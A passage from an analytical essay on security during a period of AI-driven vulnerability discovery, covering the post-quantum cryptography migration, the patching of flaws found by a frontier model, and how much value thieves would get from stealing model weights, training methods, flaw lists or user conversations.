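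Patching is also harder than the migration in one respect. The move to PQC replaces a few algorithms with a few others, and every organization can copy the same solution. The Glasswing flaws number in the thousands, and each needs a separate fix from someone who knows that program. HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme because nobody had deployed it, but the programs with these flaws are already running.

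It is not yet clear how much harm the unpatched flaws will do. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful hardening window would also produce a low number, because the aim is to fix flaws and then publish them before attackers can exploit them. The count would be a better test a year after comparable models become common.

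The pessimistic reading is more convincing for hospitals, factories and small open-source projects, and the optimistic one for browsers, phones and large cloud services. If the window lasts about a year, most people's browsers can be safe before it closes, but most embedded devices can't, however good the model is at writing patches.

### Campbell's two-to-four-year projection

AI might speed up the migration to PQC as well. Earlier estimates were five to ten years for small organizations and twelve to fifteen years or more for large ones. In a paper written within weeks of the April announcement, Campbell projects that the migration would take two to four years with models like Mythos. A small civilian agency that mostly uses cloud services would need close to two years, and a defense organization with military radios and satellites would need close to four.

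The twelve-to-fifteen-year range is for a large enterprise's full migration, while the two-to-four-year range covers only its most exposed systems. The paper states that no one is likely to complete a full migration in two to four years.

The projected time saving comes from work that specialists now do by hand, one stage after another. Finding all the cryptography in a large company takes about 6 to 18 months, and Campbell thinks a model could reduce this to days because it can read code much faster than people. Campbell considers this the best-supported part of the projection. The support is weaker for faster planning and weakest for faster changes to many systems at once, where a model can draft the new code but testing, approvals and suppliers' schedules still limit the speed. Campbell assumes no saving in official validation, internal approval procedures or hardware replacement.

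Campbell calls the range "an analytical projection, not an empirical forecast", and nobody has yet completed a large migration using such a model. The evidence that a model like this can find cryptography comes from its success at finding and exploiting flaws, a related but different skill. Campbell expects most organizations to fall short of the projection, because adding a model to an unchanged plan would save only a fraction of the time.

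The range also partly describes how fast organizations need to move rather than how fast they can. Campbell based the four-year end on the latest plausible date by which attackers would have comparable models, and admits that four years is generous because open-weight models are estimated to lag by a few months. If the lag is that short, even a two-year migration would finish well after attackers had caught up. Those attackers would still lack a quantum computer, but they could use their models to find mistakes in half-finished migrations.

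The projection is testable. Campbell predicts that companies using AI will find their cryptography in much less than the usual 6 to 18 months, but that validation and approvals will take as long as before. If these steps also get shorter, the projection was too cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the easiest access to such models, could provide early evidence if they finish their own migrations in 2027 as planned. They are an easy case, though, because they run mostly modern software and don't have to replace equipment such as hospital scanners.

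## Theft before the defenses are ready

Estimates of how long a hardening window lasts assume that attackers must wait until someone builds or releases a comparable model, but attackers could steal the weights instead. Anyone who had copied the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had the model as early as the first defenders did, when almost none of the patches existed.

Recorded encrypted traffic is useless to a thief until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists, but a thief could use most of what they might steal from an AI developer much sooner.

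### What a thief could take

How much a theft matters depends on whether the thief can use the asset immediately, how long the asset keeps its value ($x$), whether a defense added afterward still helps, and whether the owner would notice the theft.

| Asset | Usable at once? | How long it keeps its value | Does a later defense help? | Would the owner know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded ciphertext | No, it needs a CRQC | Days to decades | Only for later traffic | No |
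| Model weights | Almost, with enough chips | About a year | Only by hardening the targets | Perhaps |
| Training methods and code | Yes, for a skilled team with chips | Probably longer than one model | No | Often not |
| Lists of unpatched flaws | Yes | Until owners install the fixes | Yes, flaw by flaw | Perhaps, once attacks begin |
| Users' conversations | Yes | Decades as private data, months as training material | No | Rarely, if someone resells them |

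The list of unpatched flaws could do harm fastest if stolen, and it exists only because of the hardening window. By November, Anthropic had a list of almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, nearly all unpatched. A thief with that list would know where to look without needing the model or the chips to run it. Flaws in devices that owners rarely update, such as hospital scanners, may stay useful to attackers for years.

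Early access also creates more places to steal from. Suppose each organization in a program has a 1% chance per year of losing its list of flaws, independently of the others. With the 51 or so organizations that started Project Glasswing, the chance that at least one loses its list within a year is 40%, and with 200 it is 87%. Each loss exposes only the flaws in one organization's own code, so keeping the lists separate limits the damage.

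An unpublished attack on a cipher is a similar asset. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA expects adversaries to decrypt the data they collect once such capabilities mature, so they may be waiting for a mathematical advance as well as a quantum computer. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that an adversary could steal the discoveries that AI companies have disclosed to the US government. A few pages of mathematics stolen from an AI developer might then let the thief decrypt years of traffic recorded elsewhere. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is, because nobody has named the affected algorithms.

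People tell chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and business plans, and some of that stays sensitive for as long as a medical record does. These conversations are also valuable as training material. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which copies part of the stronger model's ability without needing its weights.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of running such campaigns since at least late 2024. They allegedly extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of requests, and used resellers to hide their identities. Developers can block accounts that behave this way. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation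 attacks* (2026), buying other people's conversations from third parties is much harder to stop. Neither the developer nor the user is likely to learn of such a sale.

### Whether model weights are worth harvesting

Model weights look like a natural target for harvest-now-decrypt-later. They are among a developer's most valuable files, and the developer has to send them over networks to the data centers that serve its customers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At the storage prices given earlier, keeping a recording of the transfer costs about $12 a year in the cloud, or a one-time $5 on tape.

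Harvesting weights also avoids the main difficulty with harvesting web traffic, which is choosing what to decrypt. A terabyte moving between two known data centers stands out. If it travels in a single session, one quantum computation is enough to decrypt all of it.

Stolen weights may lose their value before the attacker can decrypt them. If weights stay valuable for one year and a CRQC arrives in ten, only those sent after year 9 will still be worth reading. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027. Even if a CRQC arrives in three years, a pessimistic assumption, the exposed transfers would start in year 2, after both companies expect to have finished. A developer also usually controls both ends of the transfer, so it can switch to PQC without waiting for anyone else. It can also encrypt the file with AES and deliver the key by another route, which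 leaves nothing for Shor's algorithm to break.

Shaw's method for comparing quantum risk with ordinary theft supports the same conclusion. Shaw's early arrival curve gives a 2.4% chance that a CRQC appears within a year, and the late curve gives 0.4%. If a developer replaces its best model once a year and an attacker can record every transfer, then even on the early curve the expected loss from harvesting is larger than the loss from ordinary theft only if hackers and insiders have less than a 2.4% chance per year of taking the weights directly. Nobody has published a good estimate of that chance, but for a state attacker it is very likely higher.

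Weights are therefore a poor target for harvesting, and a spy agency that wants them would do better to break in. This would change if $z$ fell below $x$. For example, if the discoveries that the AI companies disclosed led within months to a practical attack on ordinary computers, transfers recorded this year would still be worth decrypting. Hybrid encryption on these links would guard against that with little overhead.

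### How fast a model goes stale

Stolen weights lose value as other people get equally good models for less money. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

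If a thief had stolen o3's weights at the start, the stolen model would by then have cost hundreds of times as much to run, at those prices, as a model anyone could rent.

The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. A thief who runs the model on their own chips doesn't pay that premium, so the early figures probably overstate how fast stolen weights lose their value.

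*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Its price index, built from about 21,000 posted prices and adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved annually. The price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens for each task. Zhu's result differs from Roodman and Bye's partly because they follow the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu follows prices across the whole market. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by 0.49 log points a year.

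The disagreement matters less for someone waiting ten years for a CRQC. Over that time, prices would fall about 1,500-fold at Zhu's rate and about 5 million-fold at the slowest rate Roodman and Bye found. Cheaper chips would also make the old weights cheaper to run, which would offset some of this, but the model's abilities would be ordinary by then.

For a thief who can use the weights now, the better measure is how soon others catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. That gap is the main reason for giving weights an $x$ of about a year. That value also fits the estimate that Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits lasted between six months and a year.

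Hacking tools may be going out of date faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict unseen text before any further training. This measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. It is one company's measure on its own code, so it is weak evidence about how quickly hacking tools go out of date.

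None of these benchmarks tests hacking, and a cheap commercial model may refuse to hack. A criminal wants the best model that will obey, so stolen weights keep their value for hacking until a comparable model with downloadable weights appears.

### Training methods and code

Stolen training methods may be worth more than stolen weights, because a thief can use them to make the next model rather than just run a finished one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training, has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type common in 2024, could perform that many in about a month. Few criminal groups could manage a training run of that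 size, but a large technology company or a state could.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the figure bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If clusters too small to monitor can train dangerous models, keeping the methods secret matters more. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's claim covers most of the year's models and that the strongest ones, such as Mythos, could still have used more.

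Methods can also be worth much less to a thief with few chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs get bigger. In his made-up example, a design that uses only part of the model for each input improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A thief limited to small runs would gain very little from stealing it.

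Computing power also limits what a thief can add to the stolen methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labor and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. A rival with the same labor and a tenth of the computing power would progress at 35% of the victim's speed. Stolen methods wouldn't change that rate, but they would let the rival start from where the victim is, without paying for all the experiments that failed along the way.

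Whether stolen methods or stolen weights are more useful depends on the thief. A state or a rival developer with plenty of chips would probably gain more from the methods than from year-old weights, while a criminal group that can't train a large model would gain more from the weights.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. They take up far less space than a terabyte of weights, and employees who remember some of them may change jobs. An eavesdropper would have more trouble picking methods out of recorded traffic, because they are scattered through ordinary messages and code, but they may stay useful for longer.

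### Steal now, exploit later

Stolen weights need no decryption. The delay before they do harm is the time the thief needs to get chips, work out how to run the model and adapt it. Call this preparation time $p$. The thief can then use the model for about

$$x - p.$$

If the weights keep their value for twelve months and preparation takes two, the thief can use them for ten months before they lose that value. A group that needs fourteen months to find enough chips gains nothing from the theft, because by then it could download equally good weights.

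The same subtraction works for a recorded message, with the wait for a CRQC in place of $p$. The two cases differ mainly in how long these periods last. Health records stay sensitive for a long time and the wait is long, while model weights stay valuable for a short time and the wait, for a capable state, is perhaps weeks.

A thief may still gain by keeping the weights, because a model can turn out to be more capable than it seemed when it was stolen. Some of the difference comes from better use of the same model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models with and without optimized prompts, tools and surrounding software, because these affect scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a blog post about the Anthropic model, argues that outside evaluators with shallow access could easily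 miss dangerous abilities. Users have much more time and will have techniques not yet invented when the evaluators ran their tests.

Further training can add even more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted unseen text about equally well after the first stage of training. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens what works. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137.

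The comparison doesn't prove that anyone could have turned a stolen GPT-4o into o3, since similar prediction scores don't make two models the same. OpenAI also had the methods and the chips. A thief who took both the weights and the training code would be in a much better position than one who took either alone.

The main reason to doubt the value of old stolen weights is that newer open-weight models will probably exist by the time someone invents a better way to train or prompt a model. The thief could apply the technique to those without having stolen anything. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are getting smarter and also cheaper to run at any given level of capability. The same reasoning applies to stolen models, since defenders can rent something better for less. This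 is less reassuring for a hospital whose scanner will have the same unpatched flaw next year, because an old model may be good enough to exploit it.

The theft might matter long after the weights are out of date if the thief uses them for AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If so, a thief could use the stolen model to help build the next one. The evaluation group METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli estimates less than half, because the company also greatly increased its computing power for research. If Tadepalli is right, a thief without a similar increase would get a smaller boost.

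This makes it hard for a developer to judge from what a model can do at release how well to guard it. A model that looks too weak to need much protection may be more dangerous a year later, when it will be too late to guard a copy that someone already has.

### How well developers protect weights

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how well a developer could prevent digital or physical theft of its weights. According to Faisal, a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers who work for governments.

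In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal's account of that report puts both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at level 3 and far short of what they need against China.

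Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because outsiders can easily miss defenses that a company doesn't advertise. But Anthropic said in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, as outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets that standard. The company and its critics therefore agree on the main point, that a determined state could probably take the weights.

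Weights become obsolete quickly, so defenders benefit from slowing a theft. To copy a terabyte over six months, a thief needs to send about 64 kilobytes per second, roughly the rate of a low-quality video stream. A developer that measured and limited the data leaving the machines that hold its weights could force the thief to go much more slowly. At 6.4 kilobytes per second, the copy would take five years, and the weights would be obsolete before it was complete. This limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and it can't be too strict on machines that have to send answers to customers.

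Protecting the weights also doesn't stop distillation. Even if a developer reached level 5, others could still copy much of a model's ability by training on the answers the developer sells.

### Protecting first what cannot be undone

The migration puts key establishment before signatures because nobody can take back traffic an attacker has already recorded. The general principle is to first protect whatever the owner can't repair afterward.

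Nobody can recall copied weights, whereas a developer can close a stolen account and a maintainer can fix a flaw from a stolen list. A developer should therefore secure the weights before it announces a dangerous capability or widens access to it. Intelligence services learn from an announcement which company has something worth stealing, and wider access can put copies of the weights in more data centers, where more staff can reach them. Anthropic did the opposite with Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April and reported in August that it could not protect models of that class against the strongest attackers.

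Harm that can't be undone may still be brief. A stolen medical archive matters for decades, while a single stolen model may matter for about a year. The larger danger is an intruder who stays in the network and takes each new model as it appears. Security improvements that come too late for this year's model still protect the next one.

Users' conversations probably belong higher on the list than a comparison with weights would suggest, because the private ones can stay sensitive for a lifetime. A developer can also protect conversations from later theft by deleting them, which it can't do with a model it needs to run.

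Devices that nobody can change later are an exception to the usual order, as firmware signatures are in the post-quantum migration. This is a good reason to give makers of hospital scanners and factory controllers early access during a hardening window, while they can still change their designs.

### The case against waiting

The companies would bear the costs of securing the weights first, while most of the benefit would go to other people. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the same security reviews, says that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers could do much more and that the government should require it. A common requirement would also keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

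Tight security slows research because fewer people can reach the weights and each experiment needs more approvals. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, progress would slow by about 12% if security rules made researchers 20% less productive and left computing power unchanged. After a year, the developer would be about six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay matters in a close race, but a successful theft could advance a rival by most of a year.

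The most serious objection to securing the weights first is that defenders would be left without help in the meantime. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that there was limited time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and other organizations. Suppose a developer's lead lasts nine months and a fix takes one month to ship. If owners install fixes as quickly as post-quantum key exchange was adopted, about 26% of machines would have the fix when the lead ends. If the developer first spends six months securing its weights, the share would drop to 7%, because other developers would keep working and the lead would still end after nine months.

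The likely thief also matters. A state that stole the weights would probably use them quietly against chosen targets, whereas a shorter hardening window would hurt every hospital. If level 3 stops criminal gangs, a developer that has reached it has a good argument for giving defenders access before reaching level 4. Customers who use a model through the developer's servers never receive the weights, so the developer can widen much of the access without putting copies in new places.

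This argument is weaker for the methods, for users' conversations and for any model that could speed up a hostile state's own research. It also doesn't justify starting late. Security work has its own migration time, so Mosca's test for live attacks applies to it too. If reaching level 4 takes two years and the next dangerous model is one year away, the developer should have started a year ago.
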